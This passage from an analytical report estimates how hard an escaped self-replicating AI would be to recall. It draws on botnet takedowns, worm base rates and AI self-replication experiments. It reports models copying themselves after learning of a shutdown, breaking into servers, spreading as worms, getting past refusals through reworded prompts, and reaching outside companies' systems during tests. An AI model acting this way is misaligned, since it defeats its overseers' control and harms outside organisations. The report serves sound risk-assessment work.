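Mozi, the botnet of routers and video recorders that kept reinfecting its devices, comes closest to a true recall among these cases. It had infected more than 1.5 million devices since 2019, according to The Record. Chinese police arrested its creators in 2021, but the botnet kept running. In *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) tracked it from July 2022 to February 2023 and found about 17,100 infected devices on an average day. That number fell by an average of only 1.3 devices a day, though the true decline may have been slightly faster because the researchers added a crawler in the first month that found more infected devices.

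In August 2023, the Mozi botnet's activity collapsed, in India on the 8th and in China on the 16th. WeLiveSecurity (2023), the research blog of the antivirus company ESET, traced the collapse to an update that somebody had sent through the botnet's own network. The update replaced the original program with a stripped-down version that still started up with the device but could no longer communicate with other machines. The new version also shut down remote-access services and blocked several of the ways into the device.

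The update carried a valid signature, so whoever sent it had the creators' private key. ESET suspected either the creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. No court order is known, and nobody has publicly taken responsibility.

Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reported that only a small fraction of the bots still worked. Yet the daily average that Mohammed and colleagues measured in 2025 was about 70% of the 2022 figure, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods. Either the update missed many more devices than it first appeared to, or the surviving bots spread again, or both.

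### Why infections grow back

The epidemic model from the previous section shows how easily the survivors of a cleanup can rebuild a botnet. In its router example, with an infection rate β of 1 per week and a cleanup rate δ of 0.5, the outbreak levelled off at 50,000 infected routers. Suppose that police now delete 99% of the copies overnight. If I* is the old level and I0 the number of survivors, the time until the outbreak is back at half its old size is

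t = ln(I*/I0 − 1)/(β − δ).

With 500 survivors, this takes ln(99)/0.5 weeks, or about nine. If police delete 99.9% of the copies, leaving 50, it takes about fourteen weeks. A cleanup ten times as thorough therefore adds less than five weeks.

Patching 60% of the routers would do more. It would lower β to 0.4, below the cleanup rate, so the outbreak would die out. Whoever designed the Mozi update seems to have understood this, because the update blocked ways of getting into a device as well as disabling the malware. Devices that didn't receive the update could still be infected.

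Getting patches installed is the hard part. The Morris worm is still the best example of quick patching, but in 1988 the administrators were experts who talked to each other every day, and a restart removed the worm. Mozi relied on weak passwords and on flaws that researchers had catalogued between 2008 and 2018, and these still kept 17,000 devices infected in 2022. Böck and colleagues studied a second botnet, Hajime, which nobody had updated since 2018. A restart also deletes Hajime, but devices kept getting reinfected, so the botnet still had about 14,300 devices on an average day.

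Internet providers could do more than the owners of infected devices. Böck and colleagues calculated that the ten networks with the most Mozi infections had 82% of the total, so in that respect the botnet was much more centralised than its design suggests. The ten companies running those networks could have isolated most of it by blocking their own customers' infected devices, but there is no sign that they did.

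If nobody patches or blocks anything, the infection lasts until people replace the equipment. Sality, for example, had a million addresses in November 2012 and about 15,000 machines in August 2026. If each address was one machine, the botnet halved every 2.3 years. Some machines will have used several addresses in a day, but even if there were only half a million machines, the half-life was 2.7 years. Sality therefore shrank by at least 97% before anyone isolated it, while its operator was still using it to steal cryptocurrency. Antivirus programs and the retirement of old Windows computers probably account for most of the decline, though nobody seems to have measured their shares.

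Some reports make the fall look even steeper. CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* says that Sality infected more than 11 million devices, but Europol's figure of 11 million is the number of internet addresses ever linked to the botnet. Europol estimates that the botnet had up to one million machines at its peak.

Replacing old devices is a less dependable way to end an outbreak in household equipment, because the new devices can be just as vulnerable. Böck and colleagues thought that most of the new infections they saw came from devices that had restarted and caught the malware again, and that the rest probably came from vulnerable devices newly connected to the internet.

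### Mirai and code that nobody can recall

Patches, server seizures and removal commands do not affect copies of the malware's source code in private files. Anyone who has the code can start a new outbreak, even after every infected machine has been cleaned.

At the end of September 2016, one of Mirai's authors posted its source code on a hacking forum, probably so that having a copy would no longer incriminate him. Three weeks later, other people used a variant in the attack that disrupted Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on to direct their visitors. Mirai's three authors pleaded guilty in December 2017 and went on to help the FBI, but catching them and getting their help had little effect on the botnets that strangers were building from the published code. Nor did it help much that Mirai was very easy to remove, since restarting a device erased the original version.

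At first these botnets competed for the same devices, but later ones infected different devices. Böck and colleagues report that Hajime and Mozi both used Mirai's method of guessing passwords, but each added other ways of breaking in, and they had only four in common. On any given day, less than 1% of the infected addresses appeared in both botnets, so taking down one would hardly have affected the other.

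If malware disappears from a device that nobody has patched, competing malware might benefit. Hajime and Mozi both close the entry points they used, to keep rivals out, and those entry points open again once the malware is gone.

In 2025 and 2026, Aisuru, which also grew out of Mirai's code, and its Android variant Kimwolf carried out some of the largest attacks on record. Akamai (2026), which protects websites from such attacks, estimated that the two had between one and four million devices, compared with 600,000 for Mirai at its peak. According to CyberScoop, Kimwolf grew quickly once its operators learned to abuse residential proxy networks, which route strangers' traffic through people's home connections.

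The American, Canadian and German operation of March 2026 targeted both botnets, as well as two others called JackSkid and Mossad. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that American investigators used seizure warrants against domain names and virtual servers, and that two months later Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States. The operation took away the operators' control but did not patch the devices, and there seems to be no public count of how many are still infected or have joined another botnet.

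In the list of cases, Mirai, Mozi and Aisuru should each have their own row, because they differ in their code and in the devices they infect. The original Mirai botnet would look fairly mild on its own row, because its copies didn't survive a restart and its authors were soon in court. The list therefore also needs a column for whether the source code became public. Without it, later outbreaks that came from Mirai's code would look like independent events.

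The table compares the methods by their best-documented cases.

| Method and case | What it required | How much it removed | Did the infection return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental kill switch: WannaCry, 2017 | Registering one web address | No copies, but it stopped the original version spreading after seven hours | Yes, altered versions within days |
| Seizure of command servers: VPNFilter, 2018 | Legal control of the command address | The operators' control, but no copies | It never left; more than a third of the networks were still infected after two years |
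| Seizure of command servers: Aisuru and Kimwolf, 2026 | Warrants and police action in three countries | The operators' control, but no copies | Unknown |
| Removal command: Emotet, 2021 | Access to the update server, a search warrant and over two years of police work | Between 50,000 and one million infections | Yes, the operators rebuilt it within seven months |
| Removal command: PlugX, 2024–25 | Control of the server and nine US warrants, over sixteen months | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Unknown; infected USB sticks could bring it back |
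| Signed update: Mozi, 2023 | The creators' private key | Most working copies, at least at first | Yes, about 12,500 devices a day in 2025 |
| Emptying the peer lists: Sality, 2026 | Detailed study of the protocol and police cooperation since 2017 | The operator's control over 15,000 machines, but no copies | Too early to tell |
| Patching and restarts: Morris worm, 1988 | Expert administrators and a worm that ran only in memory | Probably every copy, in about five weeks | No |
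| Replacement and routine cleanup: Sality, 2012–26 | Almost fourteen years | At least 97% of infected machines | It never left |
| Arrest of the authors: Mirai, 2017 | A criminal investigation | No copies | Yes, other people's versions were still active in 2026 |

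## Calculating base rates from the cases

Eleven of the programs described so far copied themselves from machine to machine and left enough evidence to count their outcomes. In the table, "unknown" means that nobody seems to have checked, and "too early" means that ten years have not yet passed.

| Program | Recalled by its author | Contained within a month | Eradicated within a year | Eradicated within ten years | Still present in 2026 |
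|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SQL Slammer (2003) | No | Yes | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Blaster (2003) | No | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sality (2003) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Conficker (2008) | No | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Stuxnet (2010) | No | Probably no | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mirai, original version (2016) | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
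| Hajime (2016) | No | Unknown | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| WannaCry (2017) | No | Yes | No | Too early | Unknown |
| NotPetya (2017) | No | Probably yes | Unknown | Too early | Unknown |
| Mozi (2019) | Unclear | Unknown | No | Too early | Probably yes |

The recall column records whether an author actually stopped the program. The earlier test was whether an author could have stopped it, but for most malware we could only guess at that. Mozi is marked unclear because nobody knows who sent the update that disabled most copies in 2023.

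A "yes" for containment doesn't always mean that defenders stopped the worm. According to Halstead and Righetti, Slammer infected 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and it stopped growing on its first day because it had almost nothing left to infect.

### From a count to a rate

In the ten cases with a clear answer, no author recalled his program. The observed recall rate is 0%, but ten cases are too few to conclude that recall never happens.

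The usual first estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an outcome has occurred k times in n trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

For recall, this is 1/12, or about 8%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the formula comes from treating every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before seeing any cases. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count.

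An upper bound answers a different question, namely how high the true rate could be before ten failures in a row would be surprising. If a share p of authors recall their programs, the chance that ten authors in a row don't is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

So if the true rate were 26%, a record like this one would turn up one time in twenty. In *Detecting a single event*, the statistician Martin Bland gets 31% for the same count because he calculates a two-sided interval and allows only 2.5% at the upper end. Both figures are called 95% limits, so analysts have to say which one they are using. A popular shortcut, 3/n, would give 30% here, but Quigley, Revie and Dawson note in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that it needs at least 30 observations.

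The 8% depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption that every rate is equally likely. That assumption implies an even chance that more than half of all malware authors recall their programs, which nobody who knows the field would have believed. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that other standard ways of representing ignorance give quite different answers when the count is zero. One of them amounts to adding half a success and half a failure, which would put the chance of recall at 4.5%. A formula that Quigley and colleagues propose, 2/(5n), gives 4%. Ten cases are too few to settle whether the best estimate is 4% or 8%.

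Using the upper bound in later calculations may seem careful, but it can make a danger look less likely. Winkler and colleagues give an example. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. A "conservative" upper bound on the rate of false alarms implied a 1.8% chance that she was ill, while their best estimate implied 5.3%, because a positive result is stronger evidence of illness when false alarms are rarer.

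The same happens with recall. Because recall is the good outcome, an assessor who uses 26% to be cautious makes an escape look easier to undo than the evidence suggests.

A bigger problem with the recall rate is that only one of the ten authors, Morris, clearly tried to stop his program while it was spreading. The rate is zero mostly because the others didn't want to stop theirs, whereas a company whose AI system had escaped would presumably want it back. The closest precedent is the Xerox PARC worm, which researchers stopped with a signal they had prepared, though it never left their laboratory. That makes one success in two attempts, but two cases are too few to support an estimate of 50%.

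For outcomes that occurred at least once, the exact method needs both an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is the rate at which the observed number of occurrences or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would. In an example from *Confidence intervals*, in the statistical handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, an inspector finds 4 defective items among 20, which gives an observed rate of 20% and a 90% interval of 7% to 40%.

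The table applies Laplace's rule and the exact method to the eleven programs, counting "probably" as a definite answer. The last column shows how far the share could move if the missing answers were all "no" or all "yes".

| Outcome | Known cases | Laplace's rule | Exact 95% interval | Possible share of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled by the author | 0 of 10 | 8% | 0–31% | 0–9% |
| Contained within a month | 4 of 7 | 56% | 18–90% | 36–73% |
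| Eradicated within a year | 1 of 9 | 18% | 0.3–48% | 9–27% |
| Eradicated within ten years | 1 of 3 | 40% | 1–91% | 9–82% |
| Still present in 2026 | 2 of 3 | 60% | 9–99% | 18–91% |
| Neither contained within a month nor eradicated within a year | 3 of 7 | 44% | 10–82% | 27–64% |

The one-year eradication rate is the most useful of these. Even the top of its interval is below 50%, so most worms like these survive their first year. This may not hold for less famous worms, because the intervals allow only for chance and not for the bias towards famous ones.

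### A survival curve with missing endings

The ten-year rate uses only three programs, because the table has no ten-year answer for the other eight. The Kaplan–Meier method from the section on persistence can use those eight as well, but applied in the standard way it gives a strange result. The estimated share surviving falls to 90% after about five weeks and stays there for the next 23 years. The drop occurs when the Morris worm dies out, which is the only confirmed ending. NotPetya had already dropped out of observation by then, so the worm was one of ten programs still being observed, and nine of the ten survived.

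That curve is almost certainly too high, because people tend to stop watching worms that are nearly gone. The next table gives a lower limit by counting every lost worm as dead from the last sighting mentioned in the earlier sections. Slammer gets two years, the least that "years later" can mean, and the original Mirai gets less than one, because its copies are hard to distinguish from its successors'. Mozi and Sality count as still running.

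| Time since discovery | Event | Programs left just before | Share surviving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | NotPetya last seen | 11 | 91% |
| 5 weeks | Morris worm died out | 10 | 82% |
| Under 1 year | Original Mirai last seen | 9 | 73% |
| 1 year | Blaster last seen | 8 | 64% |
| 15 months | WannaCry last seen | 7 | 55% |
| 2 years | Slammer last seen | 6 | 45% |
| About 5 years | Stuxnet last seen | 5 | 36% |
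| 6 years | Hajime last seen | 4 | 27% |
| 7 years | Mozi still running | 3 | 27% |
| 12 years | Conficker last seen | 2 | 14% |
| 23 years | Sality still running | 1 | 14% |

When Hajime disappears, for example, three of the four remaining programs survive, so the surviving share falls from 36% to 36% × 3/4, or 27%. Mozi then leaves the calculation while still active, which doesn't lower the curve but leaves only two programs, so the loss of Conficker five years later cuts the share in half.

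The graph shows the share of worms surviving over time, in years. One line steps down at each loss. The other assumes that every lost worm is still running, so it drops to 91% after five weeks and stays there. The lines are at 73% and 91% after one year, and at 27% and 91% after ten. The record is therefore fairly informative about the first year but provides little information about the tenth. A later sighting of any lost worm would raise the lower line.

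### Seventeen out of how many?

All of these rates are for programs that had already spread widely. The list of 17 major worms shows how much that matters.

If all 17 were still running somewhere a year after their discovery, the persistence rate is 17 out of 17. This is an assumption, since nobody seems to have checked every one. Laplace's rule gives 18/19, or about 95%, and the lower end of the exact confidence interval is about 80%.

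Suppose that programmers released 1,000 self-copying programs over the same period, and that the other 983 died out quickly. The rate is then 17 out of 1,000, or 1.7%, with an exact interval of 1.0% to 2.7%. This is more than fifty times lower, even though the worms and their histories are the same.

The 17 out of 17 is an estimate of how likely a worm is to persist once it has become a major outbreak, and the 1.7% is an estimate of how likely a newly released program is to become a major outbreak and then persist. The two are consistent, because multiplying the chance of becoming major (17/1,000) by the chance of persisting after that (17/17) gives 1.7%. An assessor will get a wrong result if he combines either figure with the wrong starting event. For example, if he estimates the chance that an AI system places one working copy on an outside machine and multiplies it by 95%, he has assumed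 that every such copy becomes a worldwide outbreak.

The interval around the 1.7% is too narrow because it treats the invented figure of 1,000 releases as exact. With 200 releases the rate would be 8.5%, and with 10,000 it would be 0.17%. The calculation also assumes that no minor worm lasted. If many worms survived for years on a few hundred machines each, they would be missing from the 17, and the rate of persistence per release would be higher.

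### Choosing the reference class

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class one uses. John Venn discussed the problem in the nineteenth century, and people long regarded it mainly as an objection to theories that define probability as a frequency. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the other main theories of probability face it as well, including those that treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. Hájek holds that probabilities are basically conditional. One can ask how likely a worm is to persist given that it is a major worm, or given that somebody has just released it, but there may be no single correct figure without such a condition.

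For example, *Base rates and reference classes*, a post on forecasting, asked 288 days into Joe Biden's presidency how likely he was to complete his term. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Excluding the five terms that ended before day 288 raised that to 49 of 53, or 92%. Death rates for men of his age gave 85%. Biden completed his term, but that doesn't show which estimate was best, because all three were high.

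Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that the problem becomes more manageable for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, because statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently. Those tools can't solve it for a single case, such as the first large escape of an AI system.

Psychologists took a more practical interest in reference classes. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predict badly because they focus on the details of the case at hand and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman's favourite example came from his time on a team writing a school textbook in Israel, whose members expected to finish in about two years. When he asked one of them, an expert on curricula, about comparable teams, the expert recalled that around 40% had never finished. The rest had taken seven to ten years by his account,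 and Kahneman's team went on to take eight.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher, turned the idea into a procedure for estimating the cost of large construction projects. The planner chooses a class of finished projects, works out how their costs compared with the forecasts, and places the new project within that distribution. The method works well for railways because there are many of them and their final costs eventually become known. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had data on 258 transport projects. A worm analyst has only a handful of cases, most without a known ending, so the estimate depends much more on which class the analyst chooses.

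There are three obvious candidates for a self-copying AI system.

The broadest reference class is all self-copying malware. It fits an AI escape at its earliest stage, when a single copy is running somewhere it shouldn't, and it includes the failures that nobody remembers. But the denominator is a guess, and many of the failures were badly written programs or viruses that depended on diskettes.

Major worms are much better documented. They suit a scenario in which the AI system has already reached thousands of machines, where their low one-year eradication rate is relevant. Using them for an earlier stage would repeat the mistake with the 95%.

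When a botnet has active operators, people repair the damage after a takedown. Eight of the takedowns in the previous section targeted such botnets. The operators of Emotet, Qakbot and Kelihos rebuilt them, and the people behind VPNFilter apparently started again with new code. The other four takedowns, of Aisuru and Kimwolf, Glassworm, Sality and the Dutch-hosted botnet of 17 million devices, all took place in 2026, too recently to judge whether the botnets will return. That makes four returns in four known cases. Laplace's rule puts the return rate at 83%, with an exact interval of 40% to 100%. If none of the other four comes back, the rate will be 50%. The press is also more likely to report a return than a botnet that stays down, so 83% may be too high.

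| Reference class | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All self-copying malware | 1.7%, if there were 1,000 releases | Will a newly released program become a major outbreak that persists? |
| Major worms | 8 of 9 known cases in the coded table | Will a large outbreak survive its first year? |
| Botnets with active operators | 4 of 4 known cases | Will the operators return after a takedown? |

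An assessor can't answer any of these questions by averaging the three rates. He should choose the class that starts where his own estimate of an escape stops. If that estimate covers only the first outside copy, he needs the broad class. The botnets are relevant if a criminal group would keep repairing the escaped system or the system would keep repairing itself. A later section discusses this correction for AI, among others.

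### How analysts misread the rates

Counting variants as separate cases can make a small body of evidence look large. The formulas above are valid only if the cases are independent. Suppose an analyst adds twenty botnets built from Mirai's published code to the recall count, and none of them was recalled. He now has 0 of 30, and the one-sided upper bound falls from 26% to under 10%. But the twenty share most of their code and the same kind of author, so they add much less evidence than twenty independent cases would.

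Another common mistake is to treat any surviving copy as lost control. Eight of nine programs (89%) outlived their first year, but these include Stuxnet, whose last known copies were contacting a security firm, and WannaCry, whose original version stopped spreading after seven hours. If we count only programs that defenders neither contained within a month nor eradicated within a year, the total falls to three of seven known cases (43%): Sality, Conficker and probably Stuxnet. This stricter count is the better starting point for the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of lost control, under which regaining control has to be extremely costly or impossible, though it is still generous because it includes Stuxnet.

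People also confuse a rate per release with a rate per year. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worm attacks costing at least $1 billion since 2009, or about 13% a year. This estimates how often somebody successfully launches such an attack. It doesn't measure how hard the worm is to remove afterwards, so it can't replace any of the rates in this section.

Converting between a per-outbreak rate and a yearly rate requires the number of outbreaks per year. If each outbreak has a 10% chance of being irreversible and three start every year, the yearly chance of at least one irreversible outbreak is 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. If one starts every ten years, the yearly chance is about 1%.

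Laplace's rule also needs care with years, because a year isn't a natural trial in the way that a release is. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 67%. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. To remove the dependence on the unit, Sevilla and Erdil recommend a different formula. After S events in a fixed period of T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is

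(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1).

Both seismologists then get 50%. For two worm attacks in 16 years, the formula gives a 17% chance of at least one in the next year. Since WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits from the same leak, an analyst could reasonably count them as one event, which lowers the figure to 11%.

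## Experiments with AI systems that copy themselves

All the rates in the previous section come from ordinary software. For AI systems, analysts have only experiments, and most of these cover just the start of an outbreak. To spread, a language model has to get into another machine, move its weights there, start them running, and leave a copy that can do the same. Researchers have tested these steps in various combinations and have usually made at least one of them much easier than it would be on the internet, so a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

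### Copying to a machine that is already open

By early 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their models on parts of the task of self-replication and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai, disagreed. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they told 32 AI systems to copy themselves without telling them how. Each system consisted of a language model and a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands and read the results. Eleven systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials.

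The researchers counted an attempt as successful if a separate copy was running on the target machine and answering queries. They mainly chose models whose weights they could download, because an agent that calls a company's model over the internet can copy only its scaffold, and that copy stops working as soon as the company switches off the model.

The system had to copy itself from one container to another on the same physical server. Containers are isolated environments that behave like separate computers. The system already had access to the target container, so the experiment hardly tested whether it could break into another machine.

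Larger models succeeded more often. The success rate rose from 10% (one of ten trials) for a model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, to 70% (seven of ten) for one with 123 billion. The exact method from the previous section gives intervals of 0.3–45% and 35–93% for these rates, so the pattern across all 32 systems is better evidence than any single rate. Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which a system working on another task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being instructed to.

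The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the steps of self-replication separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and staying there for a long time. In 2025 the researchers concluded that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the models succeeded at many of the steps and were improving quickly.

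In 15 of the 20 families, the best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts can meet it. Passing the parts separately is also much easier than passing them in a row. A model with a 50% chance at each of four steps gets through all four only about 6% of the time.

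### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined the break-in and the copying in one test. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of ten models was given the address of a web server and told to break in and install a working AI system there. The table shows the results for seven of them.

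| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

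The rates that exclude refusals are more relevant when someone releases such a system on purpose, because Air and colleagues found that rewording the request often got around a refusal, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

Each target server had one simple security flaw and no defences, and stored the login details for the whole machine where an intruder would find them. Each also had enough GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, and enough disk space for the copy. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. The researchers think finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this step.

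The good models differed from the bad ones in what they did after breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but made only two working copies. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 runs and made working copies in 29 of them. Most of the improvement was in moving about 119 gigabytes of weights and getting them to run.

The 81% needs a further qualification, because Claude Opus 4.6 did not copy itself. Its weights are on Anthropic's servers, so the researchers had it install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Any further copies would have depended on Qwen's ability, which was much lower. Qwen succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server. Copies of Qwen then succeeded in 9% of runs against a second server, and copies of those copies in 6% against a third. With one attempt at each step, all three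 would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A program could keep trying, however, and at a 9% success rate it would need about eleven attempts on average for each new copy.

For most of these tests, the researchers saved the state of a successful copy and started the next round from it. They also ran one uninterrupted chain with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had set up all four machines and provided the location of each target, and they ended the test after the third copy. A single chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a copy of a copy can still copy itself.

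The worm that CleverHans built, mentioned in the opening section, had to find its own targets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released it from one machine into an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 hosts, including servers, office computers and household-type devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, and it had no prior information about the network.

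The researchers ran the test 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts and started copies of itself on 20.4 (62% of the network). It went through an average of 5.1 generations of copies and reached a seventh generation in two runs. The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 hosts is 70%. The higher figure seems to be the share of the flaws the worm identified that it successfully exploited.

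Individual attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded only 44% of the time. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies retried the hosts where earlier attempts had failed. Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed as the easy hosts ran out. The router worm in the opening section, by contrast, doubled steadily, although 33 hosts are too few to say how a worm like the one in this experiment would grow on the internet.

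Guan and colleagues also included flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given published descriptions of those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could start using a new flaw before most owners have installed the patch, whereas WannaCry appeared two months after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used.

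The researchers planted at least one flaw in every host on the test network, and none of the hosts had software to detect or block an intruder. The researchers also gave the worm ready-made tools for installing itself, which partly explains why it copied itself to 88% of the hosts it controlled. But they deliberately gave it no ability to hide.

Most copies did not include a language model. Only five of the 33 hosts were meant to have GPUs, and in the main experiment every copy sent its questions to a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers ran. The figure of 20.4 hosts therefore measures how far the worm's software spread. A separate test on machines with real GPUs was closer to AI self-replication. In that test, the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 69% of 32 attempts.

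### Running on household devices

A model that needs a data-centre GPU can run on only a small share of the world's computers, and their owners are likely to notice it. Zhou and Freeman investigated whether a model could run on cheap household devices instead. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to run their chosen model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. So they split the model into pieces and put one on each box.

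Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-word answer takes about 17 minutes. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) explains that the researchers set up the boxes by hand. The experiment therefore shows that such devices can run the model, but not that the model could install itself on them.

The same article reports an estimate for a botnet of two million devices, about the size of Kimwolf at its peak. In groups of 15, the devices could run 133,000 copies of the model, which together would produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as many as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At the measured speed, the total would be 52,000 tokens a second. Either way, someone who captured two million TV boxes would have less computing power than a small AI company can rent.

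Smaller models run faster but make more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes running a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap circuit board that controls part of his house. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, over thirty times as fast as the TV boxes. It passed six of eight simple checks, but when he asked for a light that wasn't on its list of devices, it still issued a command to switch that light on. The test covered one evening and one board, and the model was far smaller than any that succeeded in the replication experiments.

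Zhou and Freeman tested installation separately. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got another small model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. When each copy could leave notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the model's weights. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help, apparently because the small model couldn't formulate useful questions.

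To test the full sequence, the researchers built a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and put a worm on one of them. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a working model onto all eight devices in four of five trials and onto seven in the other.

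GLM-5.2 was not copying itself either. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. One objection listed in the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) is that the controlling model ran elsewhere. Disconnecting GLM-5.2 would have left the devices with a model that hadn't been shown capable of continuing the outbreak.

The researchers had also let anyone on the network access the devices without a password. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, complained that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer also pointed out that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, which had explicit instructions to spread. These are fair objections to treating the result as a real outbreak. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman had themselves called the result an upper bound. Reuters' *AI models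 may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

They forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at the historical rate. If such a worm doubled every three days, in line with the slow spread they expect, it would take about 50 days to get from one device to 100,000, whereas Mirai infected 65,000 on its first day.

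### Which steps each experiment tested

The table separates the abilities that a self-sustaining AI worm would need.

| Experiment | Found its own targets | Broke in | Copied the weights of the model in control | Copies made further copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 11 successful systems | No | No | Yes | No |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Yes | No | No |
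| Guan and colleagues, main experiment | Yes, among 33 hosts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight devices | Yes, among eight devices | No, the devices were open | No | Yes, with GLM-5.2 in control |

The Qwen experiments come closest to the definition of AI self-replication, because Qwen broke in and copied its own weights, and the copies repeated the process. They did not include the search for targets, which Guan and colleagues tested on a network where every host was vulnerable. Someone may be able to combine the two capabilities, but every added step is another chance to fail, and a worm on the internet also has to search through many machines it can't use.

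In every experiment in the table, the researchers asked the AI system to copy itself or install another model, so the results do not show whether a system would try this on its own. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the success rate it measured on self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and their task came under pressure. An analyst worried about criminals can ignore whether systems copy themselves unprompted, because a criminal would tell the system to do it.

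### Models on real outside systems

In July 2026, AI models attacked real companies during tests. In the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model had broken into two outside companies.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, according to a company statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure*. It found three incidents in which a model went online and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, with a different organisation affected each time.

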